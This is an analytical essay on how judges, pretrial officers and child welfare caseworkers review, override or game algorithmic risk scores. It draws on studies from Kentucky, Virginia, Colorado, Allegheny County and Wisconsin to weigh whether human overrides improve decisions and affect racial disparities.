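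Some adjustments aren't misconduct, because some questions are badly designed and the person filling in the form may be the first to notice. Kentucky's assessment, according to The Intercept, rates people without a permanent address as high risk on the assumption that they will miss court. Suppose a defendant has slept on a cousin's sofa for two years and has attended every hearing. An official who enters the cousin's address arguably makes the score more accurate. The officer who counted cash jobs as employment may also have understood the purpose of the question better than the colleague who didn't.

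One way to tell whether an official is repairing a score or gaming it is to check whether they apply the same definition to everyone. An officer who counts odd jobs as employment for every defendant is interpreting the question, but one who counts them only when a defendant is a point short of a recommendation for release is acting on an opinion about that defendant. That opinion may still be right, but it belongs in an override, where the judge can see it and consider the reasons.

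If an officer correctly adjusts for a faulty question but tells nobody, the agency never learns that the question is faulty, and defendants whose officers take it more literally don't benefit.

### Scores as political cover

Judges seldom fill in the tool themselves, so they have less opportunity to manipulate the score, but they can choose when to mention it. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who presided over pretrial hearings there. By comparison, 17% of judges agreed to talk to Pruss in Pennsylvania. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the four courts.

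Judges opened most of those hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. They then cited the score when it was politically useful. When it wasn't, they said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall said that if a victim wants the defendant locked up but the judge intends to release them, the judge can point to the statute and the score and "use it as a justification". Other judges explained why they might want such a justification. One said that a judge's worst nightmare is to set a lower bond for someone who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judges in two of the four counties also have to stand for re-election.

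Judges risk more blame for releasing a defendant than for detaining one. The public hears about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but nobody can identify a particular detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can partly blame the tool if the score was low, but has ignored a warning if it was high. A judge who detains someone with a low score faces no political consequences. Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimize punitive decisions.

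That conclusion may be too strong. In Hall's own example, a judge can use the score to defend a lenient decision, which is what many supporters of these tools hoped for. The interviews can't establish which use is more common, and Esthappan acknowledges that they don't systematically capture the effect on release decisions.

Judges who use scores selectively aren't always rationalizing. A judge called Garcia rejected a recommendation of strict conditions or electronic monitoring for a 62-year-old charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack, because the high score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her decide six cases within half an hour, following a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score but was accused of a felony battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. Garcia, who had complained that the scores don't account for weapons, interrupted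 the public defender's argument for release and ordered detention.

In both cases Garcia had a reason that concerned the defendant and that the score reflected badly or not at all. Lawmakers may have wanted this when they left the decision to a judge. But almost every case contains some fact that the score leaves out, so a judge who has already decided can usually find one. To tell whether the score or the fact made any difference, researchers would need to know what Garcia would have done without it. They can't learn this from an interview, because she may not know herself.

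### Explaining away a score in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could hear caseworkers reason as they made decisions, because the human services department in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed the meetings at which teams of caseworkers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigating. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 reports.

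The county had just introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. It uses 460 predictors from records of child welfare referrals and public benefits. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. In a randomised trial, only some teams had access to the score.

The teams with access followed a set order. They went through the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and reached an initial view. They looked up the score only after that, and were supposed to take it into account in their final decision. The average case took about 12 minutes. This order helps researchers because the transcript would show if a team changed its mind after seeing the score.

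When the score matched their judgment, the caseworkers said so and moved on. One said a low score "makes sense" for a case they had decided not to investigate. They found very high and very low scores informative, but mid-range scores much less useful. A caseworker who saw a 12 called it "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. One of the judges in Esthappan's study made the same complaint about defendants with mid-range scores.

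This is understandable, because the team has to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 doesn't clearly favour either choice. But it limits how much the tool can help. In one complex case, the team was unsure whether the evidence justified an investigation, so they looked up the score and found an 8, which they thought was about as inconclusive as their own judgement.

Caseworkers often had a number in mind before they saw the risk score, and sometimes they made a game of guessing the score. They expected a long family history to produce a high one. One caseworker guessed 8 and, on hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8".

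Teams talked longest when they disagreed with the score, and caseworkers then usually explained why the tool had gone wrong. They often argued that it gave too much weight to the past. A team that had decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 said that the earlier concerns were old and that the agency had already looked into them. Caseworkers also argued that particular risk factors raised the score too much. When a report mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks, they supposed that the score was high "probably because of the alcohol". They also pointed out that the tool lacked context, such as the details of a custody arrangement or whether the person who made the report was trustworthy.

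These criticisms are sensible, but the caseworkers made them only when they disagreed with the score. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's decision. If the tool gives too much weight to family history, some of the scores the caseworkers agreed with must have been wrong for the same reason. This selective criticism is better evidence of rationalization than the content of their arguments.

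Some of the explanations were also mistaken. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and one reasoned that a score was probably low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers' three hours of training didn't cover the technical details, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. An LSE Impact Blog review (2020) of Brayne's book on policing describes users of police software developing similar "folk theories" of how their tools worked.

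Other explanations were true, and caseworkers based them on information the tool lacked, which is the kind a reviewer is supposed to contribute. The tool took no account of the new report, so its score couldn't reflect an injury that a child had just suffered. In four cases the team decided against a new investigation partly because the family was already in contact with social workers or a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another, caseworkers thought that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child was now staying overnight with a different parent and a new step-parent.

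A score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, which involved suspected physical abuse, the team had decided not to investigate because important information was missing. After a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider some lacerations that might have come from scratching, though the person who reported them couldn't rule out abuse. In the second, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After a score of 20, a caseworker was uncomfortable leaving it there, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed merging the two. Both times, the score prompted people to re-examine the evidence, and they moved towards more intervention. The transcripts don't show whether either change was right.

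Two is a small number, but it is out of fewer than 207, because only some of the teams saw scores. Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no statistically significant association. This test is less informative than the transcripts. The estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. And as with Kentucky's judges, even a strong association wouldn't have shown that anyone used the scores.

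The researchers found no principled resistance. The caseworkers looked up the scores as instructed and didn't treat the tool as a threat to their authority, unlike many of the police officers and legal professionals whom Brayne and Christin studied. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may be because the tool was new, or because caseworkers tend to have short careers and little institutional power compared with judges. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which could have discouraged open complaints. The study covers one county's early use of one tool, which the county has since updated. Still, it shows that staff can follow the procedure and hardly ever let the score affect what they do.

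### What override logs and written reasons can prove

An agency that wants to know whether its staff are reviewing an algorithm properly can usually consult a log of when they agreed with it or overrode it, along with the reasons they wrote down, but staff can produce both records without checking anything.

An official's decision can match a risk score without any independent review, so a log entry recording agreement doesn't show that a review took place. A team in Douglas County that studied a case, decided not to investigate and then found a low score has carried out an independent check. But the log can show the same agreement when a judge never read the score, or when a Virginia officer changed the answer about employment until the tool recommended release.

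Suppose an officer handles 100 cases and openly overrides 10 recommendations. In eight more, the officer leaves the recommendation in place but adds a note arguing against it. In another four, the officer re-enters answers until the recommendation changes. The officer has opposed or altered the tool's result in 22 cases, but the logged override rate is 10%, well within Virginia's limit. The four re-entered cases are the most misleading because they are logged as agreement with the tool, even though the officer changed the answers to get a different recommendation.

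This also distorts any later evaluation of the tool and the officer. If the four changes were improvements, the tool will seem more accurate than it is, and the officer will get no credit for correcting it. If they were mistakes, the officer's errors will be counted as the tool's. Either way, an evaluator who relies on the log can't work out how often the tool was originally wrong or what share of its errors the officer corrected.

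Written reasons contain more information but have a similar weakness. In Virginia an officer has to justify a formal override but not an agreement, so the file can include officers' reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. This also makes agreeing easier than overriding.

A written reason proves that someone could give one and, if its facts are correct, that those facts were available. It can't prove that they affected the decision. The officer who feared blame in rape cases could truthfully write that the charge is a violent felony. A reader of the file would see a serious reason for caution and couldn't tell that the officer was mainly worried about the pretrial office's reputation.

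People often reach a sound judgement quickly and put it into words afterwards, so a written reason is not always an excuse. A caseworker who says that a family already has a social worker may be defending a decision made ten minutes earlier, but the reason may still be true. An auditor who dismissed all such explanations as rationalization would reject correct overrides along with mistaken ones.

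Auditors can use records to expose bad reasons more easily than to confirm good ones. They can check whether a stated fact is true and whether the tool already took it into account. Such a check would have caught the explanation in Douglas County that relied on a drink-driving charge. With enough cases from the same person, auditors can also look for reasons the person gives only when they support the decision. For example, an officer might dismiss old convictions when arguing for release but never mention their age when recommending detention. If the software kept every version of an answer, auditors could also see when officials re-entered answers near the cut-off, though they would still have to ask which changes were honest corrections.

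An agency could learn how often the score changes reviewers' minds by recording each reviewer's decision before the score appears and again afterwards. The transcripts from Douglas County in effect provided such a record, which allowed Eiermann and colleagues to identify two changed decisions. To find out whether a change was for the better, the agency would also need to know what happened to the child.

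## When do overrides make decisions worse?

If a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone and orders detention, nobody will ever know whether the recommendation was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date and has little opportunity to commit a new crime. Researchers can observe only the defendants judges release, who aren't a fair sample because judges try to release the safer ones.

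Guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the guess. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city whose courts use a risk score. 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if we assume that every detained defendant would have behaved well after release, but none did if we assume that every one would have behaved badly.

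### How to compare a judge with an algorithm

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain, which the tool made in about 16% of the 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. They still took the tool into account, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed.

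Many of these overrides may reflect leniency rather than skill. A lenient judge who agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest will still reject many of its recommendations to detain. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest before their case ends. The algorithm could fill the same 80 places with the defendants who have the lowest scores. If only 11 of those would have got into trouble, the judge's choices added three cases of misconduct. The study's measure is

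Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, and the judge and the algorithm release the same proportion of defendants. A positive Δ*M* means that the judge did worse. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a Δ*M* of zero.

The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They can do this because the court runs around the clock with a rotating staff of judges, and chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Once the researchers had adjusted for the time of the shift, the judges' caseloads looked alike. The behavior of people one judge released is therefore evidence of how similar people detained by another judge would have behaved.

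Judges released different shares of the defendants who scored below a given cut-off. Some released nearly all of them, so their results show almost exactly how the whole group behaves when free. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share released, drew a straight line through the points and read off its value at 100%. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to get the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate they needed.

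The method depends on that line being roughly accurate where it extends beyond the data. In one check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone whom that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.

### Most judges did no better than a lottery

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase on the average rate, without changing how many people went free. That is about 300 extra incidents a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), gives the same estimates for judges.

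Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. A lottery would release people of average risk, so its misconduct rate would be the rate for all defendants, which the researchers put at 14.7%. The rate among people the judges released was 15.9%. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these figures imply a rate of only about 9% for those they detained. The judges as a group may therefore have been detaining the safer people.

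That last figure is very sensitive to error. If the true average were one point higher, well within the margin of error, the implied rate for detained defendants would be about 15%, nearly the same as for those released. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all, though the 90% figure is firmer.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. But the rate is a percentage of the people released, so it would have fallen even though the number of incidents rose from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants. In return, the 17 in every 100 whom judges detained would have gone free. Many people would accept that trade.

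The judges' results reflected more than luck, since a judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the period did, on average, about 0.7 points worse than it in the second half. How often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict performance.

The study doesn't show how the same judges would have done without a score, and they might have done even worse. A judge can also do better than an algorithm alone, as happened in a randomised trial in Wisconsin.

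### What the better judges did differently

To find out what separated good overrides from bad ones, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and called everyone else high-skill. The high-skill group could therefore include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. Even so, its overrides reduced misconduct by 1.5 points on average, and the low-skill group's overrides raised it by 3.5 points.

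Experience didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, and neither did gender, race, political affiliation or a law degree. Former police officers, though, were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts used to calculate them.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed mainly in how they used private information. To show this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's habits that used the same facts as the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. They then estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the judges had always acted as the model predicted. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had good reasons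 for departing from their habits. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual rules.

High-skill and low-skill judges had much the same private information. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a report that included facts outside the score, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were harsher than high-skill judges on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than high-skill judges when the report listed an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. Facts that the algorithm lacks therefore don't help judges who can't tell which ones predict misconduct.

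A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. High-skill judges reported giving less weight to demographic facts such as race when setting money bail, and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford. But the sample is small, and people don't always know what influences them.

The groups also attached different conditions to release. High-skill judges were about 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail, although the report contained nothing about the defendant's finances. The high-skill judges' better results may therefore not be due only to better prediction. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of these judges may have prevented misconduct that the algorithm had correctly forecast. That would still be a good use of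 discretion, but a court could get much the same benefit by adding treatment to the algorithm's recommendations.

The most vivid evidence of bad overrides comes from judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, returning to normal by the fourth. The later defendants had no connection with that case, and the judge was usually not the one who had released the person arrested.

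In most of the extra detentions, the algorithm had recommended release. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so the judges do not seem to have become better at spotting danger. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, a change that was not statistically significant.

The drop came mostly from low-skill judges, whose release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while those of high-skill judges hardly changed. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the overall drop.

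### Unequal overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

An average error rate can hide that judges override scores more readily for some people than for others. Kentucky judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when the state began recommending, in June 2011, that they not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk level. The recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

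Black defendants benefited less. Albright reports in a presentation of the research that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for others with the same algorithmic risk.

Racial disparities can grow after courts adopt risk scores even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) among studies that found such growth, and attributes it largely to regional differences in how far judges used the scores. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations more often than judges elsewhere, the statewide gap will widen. The result is just as unequal for defendants, but training judges to avoid racial bias would do little to change it.

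Stevenson and Doleac's own study covers the early years of Virginia's sentencing tool, which went into use statewide in 2002. Defendants just below the cut-off for low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, so the tool influenced sentences. But judges followed only 44% of its recommendations for an alternative sentence, about the same share as in 2016.

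Age was the main source of conflict. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, whereas five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult added only nine. Judges offset much of this for the youngest defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, find that among defendants with the same score and the same sentence recommended by state guidelines, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did. After the tool arrived, the likelihood of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. The 2019 version of the study estimates that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool.

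In the same comparison, Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for their own more detailed forecast, which included race as a predictor, so it is hard to argue that judges were just correcting a score that understated some defendants' risk. Judges may have known things about the offences that the records left out, and many of the sentences came from plea agreements, so prosecutors share the responsibility.

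Making judges pay more attention to the score might not have closed the gap. The 2019 version found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts where judges responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants.

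### A wrong prediction or a different aim?

A judge may expect a shoplifter to steal again and still override a high risk score because prison seems too harsh. If the shoplifter does steal again, a researcher who counts new convictions will record the override as an error, even though the judge's prediction was correct.

The best objection to studies that evaluate overrides by their outcomes is that a judge may have knowingly accepted a higher rate of reoffending to pursue a lawful aim that the score leaves out.

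In their bail study, Angelova and colleagues base their standard for a bad override on the law. Judges in the city they studied may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of missing court or a new arrest. They may not detain someone because the crime was ugly, or release someone out of sympathy. Overrides that increase misconduct at the same release rate are therefore bad decisions by the legal standard, whatever the judge was trying to do.

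The legal argument doesn't prove that the judges predicted badly, because they may have had other aims despite the law. The researchers looked for several. Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also want to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of them produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, but the judges who did well on this measure also tended to predict accurately.

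Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults affects bail decisions as well as sentencing, so that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges mispredict. That is a reasonable concern about studies that pool all ages, but Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the algorithm separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so leniency towards the young can't explain most of the result. Sympathy for particular people within a group, such as parents of small children, could still explain some of it.

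The reaction to shocking cases is much harder to defend as the pursuit of another aim. A judge who values public safety or mercy has no reason to value it more or less for a few shifts because of what a stranger did. The finding that low-skill judges did worse than a model of their own habits is also much harder to defend this way, because those habits would have included any steady preference for, say, older defendants.

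The case that overrides make decisions worse is much weaker for sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as the risk of a new crime. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, and therefore the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people are more impulsive and so less to blame. A Virginia judge who gave a 20-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggested was usually following that tradition, so there is little reason to call the decision a mistake.

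Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the Virginia judges were correcting bad forecasts. They built an alternative forecast from more of each defendant's record and found no evidence that the judges' departures from the tool tracked it. Judges were more likely to be lenient with people who were young, female or unemployed, which looks more like mercy than prediction. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise describe the departures as suggesting that judges had other objectives. They find no detectable gain in public safety from the tool and no fall in incarceration. Following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

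The judges also had little accuracy to lose by overriding the score. If you pick one person who reoffended and one who didn't, Virginia's tool gives the higher score to the one who reoffended about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The alternative forecast in Stevenson and Doleac's appendix reached only 59%. When forecasts are this weak, overriding the score for the sake of another aim causes little extra crime. It is also hard to tell whether judges know something that the score doesn't reflect.

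The objection holds only for lawful aims, however. Leniency towards the young is one, but no permissible aim of sentencing justifies a longer sentence because the defendant is Black. Avoiding blame isn't a lawful aim either, and it may affect many decisions. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges by giving them the kind of protection from blame that Esthappan's interviewees described. If that is right, some defendants had previously faced money bail because a judge feared criticism.

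Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gives a further hint of this. It could only lengthen recommended sentences, by raising the top of the range for people with high scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that low scores gave judges political protection for lenient sentences they would otherwise have been afraid to pass.

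## When have people corrected the algorithm's errors?

The best-documented case of officials correcting a risk score comes from Allegheny County, which introduced a child welfare tool in August 2016. Until December 2017, a software fault sometimes caused the tool to give wrong scores to the staff who screen calls to the county's hotline. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the county's records to study how the screeners used those scores. No agency could ethically run this as an experiment, because it would have to mislead staff about children who might be in danger.

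### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A call screener listens to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and decides whether the case needs an investigation. The tool draws on the same records. At the time, it scored each child from 1 to 20 on two risks, removal from home and another report to the hotline. The screener saw only the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag. A screener could decide against investigating a flagged family, but only with a supervisor's approval.

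The fault made some of the tool's database queries return zeros in place of real facts about a family. The researchers identified the wrong scores by comparing the score on the screen with one recalculated later from the correct data. "Wrong" here means different from what a working tool would have displayed, and the recalculated score could still be a poor forecast for a particular child. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

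The screeners took some account of the tool. A more rigorous follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, shows that their decisions changed when it arrived. The share investigated rose from 65% to 77% among families whose recalculated score warranted a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When a family should have had a flag but its displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, screeners sent an investigator as often as they did for families with a flag.

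The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners were right. In the same range of scores, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Both groups had similar displayed scores, so those scores are unlikely to explain the difference.

The evidence that screeners resisted wrong flags is much weaker. They investigated 66% of all flagged families but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval. But the follow-up found only 41 cases with a mistaken flag, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

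Fogliato and colleagues also compared these 41 cases with unflagged ones that had similar recalculated scores. The mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but both are possible signs of automation bias. Screeners may have doubted mistaken flags more than correct ones but still followed some they should have rejected.

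Following wrong scores less often than right ones is also not enough to make review worthwhile. If a reviewer rejects 43% of wrong flags and 34% of right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when more than 44% of flags are wrong. This calculation slightly understates how well the screeners do, because a correctly calculated flag doesn't always justify an investigation. For example, the county may have visited the family the month before.

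The follow-up confirms the result for scores that were too low, after adjusting for the recalculated score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families with an underestimated score as for families with a correct one. Among investigated families, the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high for those with an underestimated score.

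However, the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict from a family's records whether its score would be wrong, so the underestimated families may have been in more trouble than even the recalculated score suggested, which would have made them easier to spot. Even so, the screeners clearly looked beyond the score they were shown.

Screeners showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They also do not seem to have discovered the underlying fault by correcting individual cases, and it lasted almost a year and a half. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. They add that such a display could instead have made detection less likely, because screeners might have trusted the summary and been less inclined to check the original records.

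### A smaller racial gap than the tool's

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, which the software labels high risk. That would have meant investigating 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The county's staff, who had the score but made their own decisions, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

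Staff narrowed the gap mostly by investigating fewer Black children. Out of every 100 Black children, staff chose not to investigate 22 whom the tool would have selected, and they investigated 13 whom it would not have selected. For white children, the two kinds of disagreement were nearly equal. The published totals imply that staff chose not to investigate about 18 in every 100 whom the tool would have selected and investigated about 20 whom it would not have.

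The size of the effect depends on how the tool is assumed to work alone. Staff decisions were less unequal than the tool's at every cut-off between 10 and 20, but a cut-off of 15 produces the second-largest gap in that range. Fogliato and colleagues instead assumed that the tool would select the same share of cases for investigation as the staff did, and they used the scores actually displayed. On that basis, the tool's gap would have been 15 points, so staff narrowed it by 6 points rather than 11.

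Staff were already doing better than the tool before it arrived. Cheng and colleagues put the gap in the preceding 19 months at only about 11 points. They can't say whether the tool caused the later fall to 9, because other policies were changing too. Fogliato and colleagues find that the tool had no effect on the gap, while Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, find that it reduced disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead the research programme behind several tools of this kind. All of these studies examine the same county over overlapping periods, so they don't count as separate successes.

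By Cheng and colleagues' measure, staff made the right decision for 46.5% of children, compared with 51.0% for the tool alone. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child left home within two years or the hotline received another report within two months. A decision not to investigate counted as right if neither happened.

Tossing a coin would score 50% on this measure, so either the staff did worse than chance or the measure is poor. There are good reasons to doubt the measure. If an investigator arranges help for a struggling family and the family recovers, the decision to investigate counts as a mistake. A new report may also mean very little. The researchers watched a caseworker review a case in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times and no allegation had been substantiated. The county later stopped predicting new reports. Its human services department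 explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

Staff said they were looking for more immediate dangers, such as a home without food or a child left alone. They may be better than the tool at finding those, but the study doesn't measure this, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

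### What the screeners knew

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how staff had narrowed the gap. The most important information that staff had and the tool lacked was what the caller had just said. One caseworker complained that the score would be the same "even if it says, 'Dad killed Mom in front of the kids'". Another reviewed a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool rated the case as low risk, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before.

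Private information could also be a reason not to investigate. One family with a long history of reports and public mental health services received the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. Another caseworker described families who received high scores after an anonymous caller repeated an allegation, though the county had just investigated it and found that they were coping.

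Nine of the 13 staff also thought the tool overestimated the risk for families who were heavily involved with public services, and underestimated it for families who could pay for private therapy and so did not appear in the county's data. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for this case by case would narrow the racial gap even if staff didn't intend to. Several staff said they didn't, but five caseworkers consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

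These explanations are plausible, but some may be justifications that staff came up with afterward. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed staff the figures on racial disparities before asking how they worked with the tool to make fair decisions. Some of the staff's beliefs about the tool may also have been wrong. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

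### Better than the score, or better with it?

People with a score may decide better than people without one, which is a reason to adopt the tool. They may also decide better than the score alone, which is a reason to keep human review. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. If only the second is true, the agency could abandon the tool without making worse decisions.

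*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases but not in another 943.

Seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decisions little. The judge agreed with it in 70% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

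To see whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then got into trouble, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because cases were assigned recommendations at random, about the same share of defendants in the groups with and without recommendations would have behaved well if released on a signature.

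Suppose that share is 70 in 100. If the judge releases 60 of them without the recommendation and 58 with it, the judge must have required bail from 10 in the first group and 12 in the second. In general,

*B*(with) − *B*(without) = *G*(without) − *G*(with),

where *B* is the share of cases in which the judge needlessly required bail and *G* is the share in which the judge released someone who behaved well. Researchers can observe both terms on the right, so they can calculate how the recommendation changed the number of needless bail decisions without knowing the number itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it left the judge's overall error rate unchanged.

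The trial had no group of cases in which the tool decided alone, but the judge's disagreements with it allow a comparison between the two. In the cases where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge released 195 people for whom the tool recommended bail, and the records show how they behaved. The judge also required bail from 89 people whom the tool would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released without it.

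Suppose the judge was wrong about all 89. The judge would still have made fewer errors than the tool if fewer than 53 of the 195 got into trouble. The researchers used a more refined version of this argument and found that the tool alone did worse than the judge, with or without the recommendation. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. The tool's extra errors tended to be needless bail. (The researchers also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge as well.)

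The result comes from one judge, as a later paper on child protection points out. It also depends on treating needless bail and a missed court date as equally bad. When most defendants behave well, that standard favours whoever demands bail less often. The tool recommended bail in about 36% of cases, and a more lenient cut-off might have closed some of the gap between it and the judge. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of bail judges by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, and only 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The Dane County judge may have been as skilled as that 10%, or may just have been right to demand bail less often than the tool recommended.

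On the first claim, Dane County is not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

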